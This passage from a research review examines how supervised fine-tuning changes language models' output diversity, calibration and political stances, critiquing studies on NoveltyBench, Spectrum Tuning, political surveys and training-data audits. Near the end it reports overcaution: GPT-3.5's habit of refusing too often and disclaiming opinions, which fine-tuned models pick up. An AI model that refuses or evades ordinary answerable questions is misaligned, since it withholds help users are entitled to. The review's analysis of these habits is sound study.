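Self-BLEU measures only variety in wording. To measure variety in content, they used NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended prompts in which a classifier sorts ten responses into groups that differ in meaning. Mistral averaged 6.6 groups after ordinary SFT and 8.2 after TOFU, with about the same usefulness score. They don't report a base model's score on this test, so the results show that fine-tuning can leave more variety in content than ordinary SFT does, but not how much ordinary SFT removed.

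Some of the varied answers that TOFU preserves contain errors. One joke from the TOFU-trained model explains that firefighters fight because they have nine lives. On Minerva, a set of science problems, a maths model trained with TOFU solved 38.6% at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 30.9% after ordinary SFT, and its average success rate barely changed. On GSM8K, the same model's figure for 16 attempts rose from 81.7% to 88.0%, but its average success rate fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. Klypa and Cherednichenko describe such declines as slight, which understates this 13.3-point drop.

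Counting distinct valid answers tests the objection more directly, because it excludes errors. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) built 22 tasks with many correct answers that a program can check, and took 100 samples per task from three pairs of base and instruct models. Given only a description of the task, the base models were valid less than 20% of the time and produced about 6 distinct valid answers on average, compared with 12 for the instruct models. This result supports the objection most strongly. But with three example answers added to the description, the base models produced 44 distinct valid answers and the instruct models 21. The base models already had the wider range of correct answers and needed examples to show what kind of answer to give.

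On two sets of open-ended chat prompts, the base version of Gemma-3-12B produced more distinct valid responses than the instruct version, although a smaller share of its responses were valid. The base model was given a few example chats in its prompt. Four people checked each response, which counted as valid if at least three accepted it, and a classifier removed near-duplicates. These comparisons cover all of post-training, so they don't isolate the effect of SFT.

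### Matching a distribution and responding to examples

Coverage measures only whether acceptable answers appear. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish it from two related abilities. Distributional alignment means producing answers in the right proportions, for instance by giving each answer to a survey question as often as a country's residents do. In-context steerability means changing those proportions in response to new information in the prompt. If the prompt shows how one person answered ten survey questions, a steerable model uses those answers to predict that person's eleventh.

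To measure how closely each model matched the target distribution, the researchers rescaled its probabilities for the valid answers to total 1, which removed any probability given to off-topic text. They then computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Across seven datasets and three model families, the divergence averaged 0.083 for base models and 0.228 for instruct models. The researchers say that instruct models did worse on every task, but in one of the 21 comparisons in their table, Llama's instruct model was better than its base model at predicting random draws from an urn.

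Steerability, measured by how accurately a model predicts answers from examples, also fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons between a base model and its instruct version, and rose in seven. On eight ordinary tests of knowledge and ability in the same format, accuracy rose in eight of 24 comparisons and fell in two. Instruct models can therefore still learn a task from examples, but they are harder to move away from their prior.

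Much of the damage was to how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy. When Gemma-3-12B predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, its accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but its average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to people's real answers fell from about 22% to less than 2%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on the same test rose from 0.015 to 0.223.

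### Training on more than one answer

Sorensen and colleagues' remedy, Spectrum Tuning, is SFT with the ordinary loss but different data. They gathered more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including survey responses, people's preferences between chatbots, random draws and collections of poems. Each training example contains a task description followed by outputs in random order, each preceded by an input if the task needs one. The loss covers only the outputs, and training lasts one epoch.

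Suppose the description is "names that people give their cats" and the outputs are Biscuit, Luna and Inspector. When the model predicts the first name, it has only the description, so it gets the lowest average loss by spreading its probability over cat names in realistic proportions. By the third name, it can also adjust its predictions to any pattern the first two names suggest. In 20% of training examples, the software drops the description and leaves the first output out of the loss, so the model has to infer the task from the outputs alone.

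The ablations isolate the effect of the data by changing one part of the method at a time. The numbers are averages over the three model families. The middle columns show how many distinct valid answers appeared in 100 samples.

| Model | Description only | Three examples | Both | Divergence from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 | 0.083 |
| Instruct | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 | 0.228 |
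| Base + 3,900 sequences, tasks with one right answer | 12.7 | 21.2 | 39.5 | 0.111 |
| Base + 3,900 sequences, varied answers | 21.8 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 0.086 |
| Base + 38,800 sequences, varied answers | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 | 0.069 |
| Instruct + 38,800 sequences, varied answers | 33.4 | 42.0 | 45.2 | 0.069 |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative for SFT because they use the same base models, format and amount of data. After training on tasks with one right answer, the models' count with three examples fell from 37 to 21, as low as the released instruct models' count. After training on varied answers, it fell only to 35.5. The two datasets also differ in subject matter, so the number of answers may not explain the whole gap. The gap also almost disappears when the models are given both a description and examples. Still, the comparison is good evidence that SFT alone can narrow a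 model's answers but doesn't always do so.

The long series of outputs is not essential either. Sorensen and colleagues trained models on the full dataset but computed the loss only on the first output of each series, which is close to ordinary SFT. These models did just as well when given only a description, producing 37.9 distinct valid answers, but worse when given three examples and no description, producing 33.0 instead of 42.1. The series mainly teaches a model to use examples, while much of the coverage comes from the varied answers in the data.

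The last row of the table shows that the narrowing can be reversed. When applied to instruct models, the same training roughly doubled or tripled the number of distinct valid answers and lowered the divergence below that of the base models.

Spectrum Tuning has drawbacks. The tuned models scored about as well as their base models on standard tests of ability, and generally worse than the instruct models. They also often failed to follow specific requests, such as a limit of five words, which may be why they did no better than the base model on one of the two sets of chat prompts. They mostly only matched the base models on steerability. The method also uses the instruct models' vectors for two or three formatting tokens. Without those vectors, the count from a description alone fell from 36.7 to 28.0 or lower.

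### Teaching a model to choose at random

If a model is asked for a random day of the week, each day should come up about one time in seven. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* tests whether SFT can teach models to meet such targets. It calls the models before this training "base", but the Gemma and Llama checkpoints were instruct versions, and the researchers had to switch off reasoning in the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models, which suggests that those had been post-trained too. The study therefore measures how well SFT can widen a distribution that earlier post-training may have narrowed.

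The researchers trained the models on requests for a single random number from a stated mathematical distribution. For the soft-target version, they calculated the correct probability of each next token. Suppose each digit is a token, and the number should be 10 with 50% probability, 12 with 30% and 7 with 20%. The first digit should then be 1 with 80% probability and 7 with 20%. After a 1, the next digit should be 0 with 62.5% probability and 2 with 37.5%. For the hard-target version, they drew numbers from the distribution and trained on them with the ordinary SFT loss. They did this for two epochs, with 16 new draws per prompt in each.

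Both versions reduced the error on 12 kinds of distribution that were not in the training data, typically by a factor of two to four. The error is calculated only from valid numbers, so better formatting can't explain the improvement. Training on numbers also made answers in words more varied. On 102 requests for things such as a random city, food or animal, the number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability grew by a factor of ten to a hundred. NoveltyBench's usefulness scores, which count only good responses that differ from earlier ones, also rose for most models, which suggests that the added variety was not just nonsense. Some models became worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic.

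The two versions showed no statistically significant difference when trained for the same number of updates. The hard-target version is ordinary SFT except that the same prompt appears repeatedly with different answers. This was enough to widen the distributions of models that had already been instruction-tuned, without a new loss or access to the correct probabilities.

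## Political surveys of models and audits of their training data

When SFT narrows the range of a model's answers, the remaining answers may favour one side of a political issue. Measures of confidence and variety can't show which side, so researchers ask models political questions before and after post-training and classify the political content of the training data.

In an early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues asked models survey questions on politics and other subjects and had them answer with a single token. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues cite this study in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) as evidence that RLHF changes the political positions a model expresses. Their own survey and another from 2025 both find base models near the centre and instruct models to the left of them. But the evidence that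 base models are neutral is weak, so these results don't establish that post-training biases an otherwise neutral model.

### Two surveys of base and instruct models

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, collected 89 political statements from the World Values Survey (an academic questionnaire) and the Political Compass Test (a popular quiz). For each statement, they had GPT-4 write a reworded version and a version taking the opposite political side. They combined all three versions with ten ways of asking, such as "Give your opinion on the provided statement", and ran each prompt three times on each of 11 models, producing 88,110 answers. Four were base models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, and the other seven were instruct models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

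A classifier sorted the answers into agreement, disagreement, neutral and unrelated. For the statements from one side $d$, left or right, the researchers counted the answers that agreed ($A_d$), disagreed ($D_d$) or stayed neutral ($N_d$), and computed

$$\text{Bias}_d = \frac{A_d - D_d}{A_d + D_d + N_d}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{\text{Bias}_{\text{right}} - \text{Bias}_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

The score runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). If a model agrees with 80% of left-wing statements and 20% of right-wing statements, and disagrees with the rest, its biases are 0.6 for the left-wing statements and −0.6 for the right-wing ones, and its score is −0.6.

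The base models all scored around zero, and in all three open families the instruct models scored further left. No model was clearly on the right. GPT-4 was fairly close to the centre and GPT-3.5 was well to the left. GPT-3.5 scored further left on the quiz than on the academic questionnaire, so the size of the shift is less certain than its direction.

Aldahoul and colleagues placed models on the same scale as American voters, using 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, which surveyed 60,000 people. They did the same with the 2024 edition. The scale is the first principal component of the answers, the weighted sum that captures the most variation between respondents. On the 2022 scale, strong Democrats averaged −3.06 and strong Republicans about 4.2.

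They gave the questions to the base and instruct versions of three models, five times in each of two orders of the answer options, and used each version's most common answer to each question. The table shows how far each instruct model was to the left of its base model.

| Model | Shift on 2022 scale (points) | Shift on 2024 scale (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
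| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The base models mostly scored within about a point of voters who lean to neither party. The exception was the base Llama model, which scored −1.73 on the 2022 scale, between weak and strong Democrats. All three instruct models scored about −2.75 on that scale, close to the average strong Democrat. Qwen's shift from base to instruct was nearly half the distance between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

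In this comparison, post-training means SFT together with RLHF, so the shifts can't be attributed to SFT alone. Each model also had to pretend to be a US voter and answer in one word, which is not how most people use an assistant. But a liberal lean also appeared when Aldahoul and colleagues gave five current assistants the political questions from 883 real ChatGPT conversations and had a panel of three language models judge the replies. Every assistant gave more liberal replies than conservative ones, by 7 to 24 percentage points, although most replies were neutral and the judges agreed with one another only moderately.

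A political lean in a model's answers doesn't necessarily change people's opinions. In an experiment with 1,523 people, a three-minute conversation with a model that had no instructions to take a side shifted opinions by −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Telling the model to argue for one side raised the effect by 10.6 points.

### What a score near zero can mean

Very different models can get the same score from Faulborn and colleagues' formula. The models in this table are invented.

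| Model | Left-wing statements | Right-wing statements | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets out both sides every time | All neutral | All neutral | 0 |
| Agrees with whatever it reads | All agree | All agree | 0 |
| Answers at random | Half agree, half disagree | Half agree, half disagree | 0 |
| Left-wing on half the issues, right-wing on the others | Half agree, half disagree | Half agree, half disagree | 0 |
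| Left-wing on every issue | All agree | All disagree | −1 |

Only the first model is neutral in the everyday sense. The second and third have no stable position, and the fourth would give a user a one-sided answer on every issue. Faulborn and colleagues intended this, because they define political bias as a consistent lean, and a model that argues for both sides doesn't have one. Their result of zero means they found no consistent lean, which is a weaker claim than neutrality.

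At least one of the base models averaged near the center because its answers leaned in opposite directions under different prompts. Base Llama 2 7B leaned moderately left with the prompt that asked for an opinion, but strongly right with the prompt "Please respond to the provided statement". Most of the instruct models changed much less from prompt to prompt, although GPT-3.5 was an exception. A researcher who used only one of the ten prompts might therefore have called the same base model left-wing or right-wing, depending on the prompt.

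Many of the base models' answers were also unusable. Faulborn and colleagues excluded unrelated answers and any that their classifier labelled with less than 90% confidence. The confidence cut-off alone removed about a third of the data. The base models lost so many answers that their scores have much wider margins of error than the instruct models' scores. The researchers acknowledge that asking a base model to respond to a statement may be a poor way to measure its politics, since it was never trained to respond to prompts.

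Aldahoul and colleagues found an even clearer case of a model failing at the task in Mistral Nemo, the fourth model in their original comparison. Its base version answered "Support" to every question when that option was listed first, and "Oppose" to every question when the order was reversed, so it was always choosing the first option. Averaged over the two orders, its answers would have looked perfectly balanced on every policy in the survey. They excluded the model, but it was one of only four base models they tried, so this problem is probably not rare.

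The other three base models passed the same check, giving matching answers in the two orders more than 85% of the time. This rules out a strong preference for the first or second option, but not a preference for the word "Support", because a model that supports every proposal gives the same answers in either order. Since the survey includes both liberal and conservative proposals, such a model would also tend to score near the middle. Reversing the statements themselves, as Faulborn and colleagues did, would detect this preference.

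### Variance and consistency

To measure how consistent a model's politics are, Aldahoul and colleagues coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1 and took the variance. The base models' variance was at least as high as the median voter's (about 0.79). The instruct models' variance fell to the level of strong partisans (about 0.61). Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that post-training both moves models to the left and makes their positions more coherent.

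The second finding mostly repeats the first. If every answer is +1 or −1, then every squared answer is 1, and for answers with mean $m$ the variance is

$$V = 1 - m^2$$

If $c$ is the share of conservative answers, then $m = 2c - 1$. The variance is 1 for an even split, 0.79 for a 27/73 split, and about 0.62 for a 19/81 split. A model that goes from a nearly even mix to mostly liberal answers must therefore have a lower variance. The variance also can't distinguish a model with firm liberal views on half the issues and firm conservative views on the rest from one that answers at random, because it is 1 for both.

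The same released assistants can look partisan or evenly split depending on the questions. Their variance averaged 0.60 on the voter survey. Aldahoul and colleagues asked them to decide US Supreme Court cases and coded each vote by whether it matched the usual Republican or Democratic side. The median variance on these cases was 0.99, close to an even split. The researchers note that the political direction of a case is rarely obvious from its text. If so, the models scored as balanced because they did not identify which answer was the liberal one.

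Two models can also have nearly the same average lean but differ widely in how often they take a side. In the ChatGPT conversations, the original replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 13% liberal, 81% neutral and 6% conservative, a lean of about 6 points. Grok 4.1 Fast's replies were 20% liberal, 66% neutral and 13% conservative, a lean of about 7 points. Grok took a side in about a third of its replies, compared with about a fifth for the older models.

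How firmly a model holds a position is a further question. A model can repeat an answer every time and still abandon it when the conversation supplies new information. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, propose a measure of this for factual claims. Let $X$ be the other statements that the model either believes or leaves open, and let $t$ be the probability above which a claim counts as believed. The stability of a belief $P$ is

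$$\gamma(P) = \frac{|\{x \in X : \Pr(P \mid x) > t\}|}{|X|}$$

A model can assign two claims the same 90% probability even though their stabilities differ. If the first claim's probability stays above the threshold when it is paired with nine of ten other statements, but the second's does so with only four of the ten, their stabilities are 0.9 and 0.4.

Dies and colleagues found that in 12 instruct models, the probability of a claim typically explained less than half of the variation in its stability. When they repeatedly challenged the models in conversation, less stable beliefs changed more than stabler ones with similar probabilities in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The subjects were the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, so none of this is evidence about political stances. The method would also need changes to work for politics, because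 it depends on a probe trained on statements labelled true, false or neither, and policy positions have no such labels. But the results are a reason not to treat a repeated answer from a base or instruct model as a firm position.

### Neutral by whose standard

Even a base model with stable answers and a score of exactly zero would be neutral only by the scale's own standard. Aldahoul and colleagues make this objection to much of the literature. They argue that political bias usually means a departure from neutrality, so it cannot have an agreed definition until neutrality does. They prefer to describe where a model's answers fall among those of real legislators, judges and voters.

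The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored −1.73 on the 2022 scale. Its score on the 2024 scale can be estimated at somewhere between −0.2 and −1.1, based on where the instruct models fell and how far Llama had moved. The model was the same, but the questions and the voters had changed, so it looks clearly Democratic on the 2022 scale and may look nearly centrist on the 2024 scale.

This is a serious problem for the claim that base models are neutral. It matters much less for the finding that instruct models are to the left of their base models, because that comparison needs only a common scale, not a neutral point, just as the difference between two temperatures doesn't depend on where zero is set. A researcher studying the effect of SFT can therefore ask how far the stance distribution moved, in which direction and on which issues, without defining neutrality.

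### The political content of training data

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training data of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia to look for the causes of models' political leanings, which can't be found by surveying the models. They chose these models because the developers had used different corpora and made the data public. They drew a random sample of documents from each large corpus, excluding code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, then classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with non-political text counted as neutral.

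| Dataset | Use | Left (%) | Right (%) | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 pretraining | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3 mid-training | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3 SFT | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | OLMo 3 DPO | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

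Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio was by far the highest in the SFT mix, even though that mix had less than half as much political text as Dolma 3. This was mainly because right-leaning text was so scarce in the SFT mix. The share of left-leaning documents was about 40% lower than in Dolma 3, while the share of right-leaning ones was more than 80% lower. The data for OLMo 2, an earlier model from the same developer, showed the same pattern more strongly, with 2.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in pretraining and 11.8 in SFT.

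A model lowers its SFT loss by matching the proportions in the data, so figures like these suggest which way SFT should move it. Among the political documents, 64% lean left in Dolma 3 and 86% in the SFT mix. A model that perfectly matched Dolma 3 and then the SFT mix would go from a left lean of 28 points to one of 73. This is only a rough guide, because the two sets of documents cover different topics and few are direct answers to policy questions. The count for the DPO mix is even harder to interpret, because a pair in which both answers lean left may not push the model left.

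Counting documents by side also ignores what they are about, so Ceron and colleagues classified documents by their stance on eight policy issues, such as migration, social welfare and environmental protection. If $S$ documents support a policy and $O$ oppose it, the stance of the dataset is

$$\frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

A dataset with 40 documents in favour of more welfare spending and 20 against has a stance of 0.33 on that issue. On each issue, all six datasets leaned in the same direction. The SFT mix was significantly more one-sided than the pretraining corpora on five issues, including the three just named, and the DPO mix was significantly more one-sided on three. So the SFT data generally favour the same political positions as the web, but more strongly.

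### How far to trust the classifiers

All these counts depend on language models' judgement. On 2,923 news articles that people had labelled, the classifiers found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. They mistook many of the rest for neutral. If they made the same errors on the training data, the true ratios would be higher than those in the table.

Conversely, the classifiers may have mislabelled neutral documents as left-leaning. This risk is greatest for the SFT mix, where more than 97% of documents were classified as neutral. If the classifiers had mislabelled just one in a hundred neutral documents this way, those errors would make up over 40% of the left-leaning total. Some of the SFT documents they labelled as political also appear to be safety examples, since the keywords of one common topic include "assistant", "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful".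 Whether a polite refusal to repeat a stereotype counts as left-leaning depends partly on how the term is defined.

Ceron and colleagues tried to confirm the imbalance without a classifier by counting articles from news outlets with a known slant. About 85% of the matching documents in Dolma 3 came from left-leaning outlets. But their list had 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, so taking the same number of articles from every outlet would produce a corpus that was 79% left-leaning. They also couldn't run this check on the SFT and DPO data, which have no web addresses. The ratio of 6.28 therefore depends on the classifiers alone.

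The classifications by policy issue are more reliable in some areas than others, because the classifier is unlikely to be reliable where people disagree about the correct label. Two people labelled 200 documents as a test set, and their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.89 for environmental protection but only 0.48 for restrictive financial policy.

### Comparing the data with the models

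Ceron and colleagues next measured the models' own stances on the same eight issues. They used 239 statements from European voting advice websites, which match people with parties. They asked about each statement in 72 ways, including negated and reversed forms, and collected 30 answers to each prompt, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. Post-training changed the strength of OLMo 3's stances on the issues but not their direction, which was generally to the left. The base model had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight issues.

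They then computed the correlation between the eight stances in each dataset and the eight stances of the model trained on it.

| Model | Dataset | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 after SFT | SFT mix | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 after DPO | DPO mix | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

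The intervals are wide because there are only eight issues. Those for OLMo 3 overlap so much that the rise from 0.91 to 0.96 could easily be due to chance. Pythia's correlation isn't statistically significant, probably because the model gave so many invalid answers.

The correlation also can't show whether SFT made the lean stronger, because multiplying every stance by the same positive number leaves it unchanged. If a dataset has stances of 0.3, 0.6 and −0.3 on three issues, a base model with stances of 0.05, 0.1 and −0.05 correlates perfectly with it. So does a tuned model with stances of 0.4, 0.8 and −0.4, which are eight times as strong as the base model's. A high correlation before SFT means that the base model already had the issues in about the same order as the dataset, but it doesn't show whether a user would notice the lean.

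Nor does a high correlation identify the dataset that caused the lean, since the corpora are so alike. For a model $M$ and two datasets $A$ and $B$, the correlations must satisfy

$$r_{MB} \ge r_{MA}\,r_{AB} - \sqrt{(1-r_{MA}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}$$

OLMo 3's base model has a correlation of 0.92 with Dolma 3, which has a correlation of 0.95 with The Pile. The model's correlation with The Pile must therefore be at least about 0.75, even though The Pile is not part of its training data. That is higher than Pythia's correlation with The Pile, which Pythia was trained on. A useful baseline would be each model's correlation with corpora it was not trained on. If those correlations were just as high, the results would show that models and web text have similar political leanings, but not that a particular dataset caused a particular model's leanings.

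Ceron and colleagues state that their evidence is correlational, and they don't recommend balancing the data. Like Fisher and colleagues, they consider real neutrality impossible, but their reason is that giving every opinion an equal chance could promote views that violate constitutions or human rights, such as defences of Nazism. They want developers to document what their data contain, so that others can trace a model's behaviour to its sources.

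### Whether SFT creates the lean or strengthens it

The two research groups draw nearly opposite conclusions. Aldahoul and colleagues write that the alignment step introduces the partisan lean or substantially amplifies it, and that pretraining data are not its main source. Ceron and colleagues write that the match between a model and its data is established during pretraining. Separating the direction of a lean from its size resolves much of this conflict.

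Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements across eight issues, or about 30 per issue, and collected more than 60,000 answers per model. If those answers were independent, a stance of just 0.02 would be statistically significant. A comparison using 46 survey questions, with one answer to each, would not detect a lean that small. A base model can therefore lean left on most issues in Ceron and colleagues' test and still score near the centre of Aldahoul and colleagues' scale. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B also fits this explanation, because it was already on the Democratic side in 2022 and post-training moved it further that way.

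The reason the lean grows is less clear. SFT might change the model's political prior, or it might only teach the model to answer the question. Suppose a base model's stance on welfare spending is 0.6, but only 30% of its answers respond to the question and the rest are random and average to zero. The measured stance is then 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18. If SFT only taught the model to respond every time, the measured stance would more than triple to 0.6 without any change in the model's prior.

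This explanation probably accounts for part of the increase in OLMo 3, since Ceron and colleagues themselves attribute the base models' weak stances to their trouble with following instructions. It works less well for Aldahoul and colleagues' models. Suppose a base model answered a share $f$ of the questions by their content and guessed at random on the rest, so that half of its guesses matched when the options changed places. The two sets of answers would then agree at a rate of

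$$f + \frac{1-f}{2}$$

For this to exceed 0.85, $f$ must be above 0.7. If random answers score about zero, guessing would move a true score of −2.75 only to about −1.9. The base versions of Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 7B scored slightly above zero, so random guessing can't explain most of their shift, though a tendency to support every proposal still might.

Post-training probably strengthened a lean that OLMo 3's base model already had. The SFT data are a plausible cause because they contain the same stances as the pretraining data in a more one-sided form. In Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 7B, the lean may be largely new, but outsiders can't audit all of their training data, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of RLHF. OLMo 3 is the only family whose data and models Ceron and colleagues could examine at every stage they studied, and one developer's choices may not be typical.

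A controlled experiment could test whether the political lean comes from political documents in the SFT data or from learning to answer questions. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of a base model on the full SFT mix and another on the same mix without its political documents, then give both the same survey. If the lean grew equally in both copies, learning to answer questions would be the more likely cause. If it grew much more in the first copy, the political documents would be responsible for the difference. Measuring stances at several points during SFT would also help, because they might keep shifting after the share of valid answers levels off.

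## Stances followed from checkpoint to checkpoint

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned base models, saved a copy every few hundred steps and asked every copy the same questions. They then applied preference optimization and kept measuring. This design separates the effects of SFT from those of later stages, which surveys of released models can't do. They conclude that SFT largely sets a model's stances and that preference optimization rarely changes them. The evidence about SFT is good, but the claim about preference optimization needs more qualification, because it reversed a model's stance almost completely in some of their runs.

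### Questions, answers and labels

The questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts about values, written by people in 75 countries. Bhatia and colleagues had GPT-4o turn statements into questions, grouped the questions by subject and picked 11 topics on which people disagree, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. After filtering out questions that didn't call for a value judgement, they drew 50 per topic, or 550 in all.

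Each copy of a model answered each question five times. GPT-4o then read the question, the answer and the name of the topic, and labelled the answer as support, neutral or oppose. The label describes the stance on the topic, so "No" in reply to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" counts as support for immigration. The researchers used the probability GPT-4o gave to each label, not just its top choice. For stance $s$ on topic $T$, a model's share is the average over all questions and answers:

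$$v(T)_s = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} p(s \mid x, y_i, T)$$

If the five answers to one question have support probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.7 and 0, that question contributes 0.5 to the average for support.

### Drift magnitude and drift time

Drift magnitude is the change in a share between two checkpoints $t$ and $t'$:

$$M_s(t, t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

Suppose a base model's answers on immigration are 50% support, 20% neutral and 30% oppose, and after SFT they are 38%, 58% and 4%. The drift magnitudes are −0.12, +0.38 and −0.26. They add up to zero, since the three shares always total 1. (The starting shares are invented, but these are the changes that Bhatia and colleagues report for Llama-3-3B after training on one of their datasets.)

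Drift time is the fraction of the training steps that a stance's share takes to come within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. Suppose a run lasts 5,500 steps, with a checkpoint every 500. The neutral share rises from 0.20 to 0.55 at the first checkpoint and later peaks at 0.60. If the interval around the peak is 0.52 to 0.68, the share is inside it by step 500, and the drift time is 500/5,500, or about 0.09.

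A low drift time is informative only when the drift magnitude is large. With 50 questions and a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, the interval extends about 0.08 on either side of the peak. A share that never moves by more than 0.08 is already inside the interval at the first checkpoint, so its drift time is low however slowly it changes.

### Two datasets, two different results

Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, for three epochs on each of two datasets. The first, WildChat, consists of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and they used about 256,000 English examples from it. The second, Alpaca, has about 47,000 training examples, which an older OpenAI model wrote starting from 175 examples written by people.

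On immigration, Llama-3-3B's neutral share rose by 0.38 with WildChat and by only 0.01 with Alpaca. With Alpaca its support share rose by 0.15 instead. These are the changes on some of the other topics for the same model:

| Topic | WildChat: support / neutral / oppose | Alpaca: support / neutral / oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.30 / +0.73 / −0.43 | +0.15 / +0.10 / −0.25 |
| Progressive economic and social policies | −0.38 / +0.66 / −0.28 | +0.03 / +0.14 / −0.17 |
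| Death penalty | −0.17 / +0.48 / −0.31 | −0.07 / +0.04 / +0.04 |
| Climate change action | −0.03 / +0.25 / −0.21 | +0.10 / 0.00 / −0.10 |

Fine-tuning on WildChat raised the neutral share in all four models on all 11 topics, by 0.10 to 0.76. Fine-tuning on Alpaca had a much smaller and less consistent effect. Averaged over the topics, it raised the support share by about 0.08 in Llama-3-3B and by 0.03 in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-4B, it raised the support share on immigration by 0.01.

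The datasets differ in the same direction as the models. When Bhatia and colleagues labelled samples of the training data, 72.3% of the WildChat items were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca items were supportive. We would expect this match from the SFT loss. Bhatia and colleagues kept the base model the same and changed only the dataset, so their experiment is better evidence of a cause than the correlations Ceron and colleagues found between OLMo 3's training data and its political stances.

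But the datasets differ in size as well as stance. WildChat is over five times larger, so training on it took over five times as many steps at the same batch size and number of epochs. Isolating the effect of stance would require training on two versions of WildChat that differ only in how many neutral answers they contain.

WildChat records how people use a chatbot, and Alpaca was built to teach a model to follow instructions. Neither was meant to teach values, but a developer who picked one of them to improve general helpfulness would also have affected how often the model takes sides on abortion. The usual tests of ability would not have revealed the difference in stances, because Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, fell only from 73.0% to 71.3% with WildChat and to 69.8% with Alpaca.

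### How early the change comes

Nearly all the large changes have a drift time of 0.09, which Bhatia and colleagues take as a sign that SFT sets stances very early. But 0.09 is the lowest value in their SFT results and corresponds to the first checkpoint they saved, so the results can't distinguish a change that took 50 steps from one that took 500.

What counts as "early" also depends on the size of the dataset. With 128 examples per step, the first WildChat checkpoint came after 64,000 examples, more than the whole Alpaca training set contains. A developer with a few thousand examples therefore can't tell from that checkpoint whether they are enough to move a model's stance.

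The gap between checkpoints also leaves open a question about the earlier political surveys, namely whether SFT changes a model's prior or only teaches it to answer. The base models saw each question followed by the word "Response:", and base models often wander off the subject. GPT-4o was told to label any answer that avoids taking a stance as neutral, so rambling would have raised the base models' neutral shares. Learning to answer should have lowered those shares. Fine-tuning on WildChat raised them instead, so the true increase may be larger than the reported one.

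When Llama-3-3B was fine-tuned on Alpaca, its support for immigration rose almost entirely because its opposition fell, while the share of neutral answers barely changed. This looks like a change in the model's prior, since a model that was only learning to answer would have given fewer neutral answers.

### Neutral answers and balanced answers

SFT on WildChat made Qwen3-4B more neutral, whereas in the political surveys, instruct models were further from the centre than their base models. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B answered the question about closing the gates with "No" and a list of the benefits of immigration. After SFT, it said that as an AI it had no personal opinions, then set out the arguments on each side.

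This habit probably comes from ChatGPT's training. Bhatia and colleagues attribute it to GPT-3.5, which is known for refusing too often and avoiding positions. The original ChatGPT replies in Aldahoul and colleagues' sample were also mostly neutral. SFT on such replies teaches a model the same habit, even if that model never goes through a preference stage.

Some of this neutrality may be refusal. A model that learns to refuse becomes more balanced in stance but loses coverage. GPT-4o's neutral label includes both refusals and answers that explain both sides, so we can't tell from the 0.38 rise which of the two Llama-3-3B had learned.

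A rise in the neutral share doesn't guarantee balance among the remaining answers either. Llama-3-3B's share of answers supporting immigration fell by 0.12, while its share opposing immigration fell by 0.26. In the invented example, the lean towards support therefore grows from 20 points to 34, although the model takes a side far less often. For Qwen3-4B, support fell more than opposition on the same topic, by 0.22 compared with 0.14.

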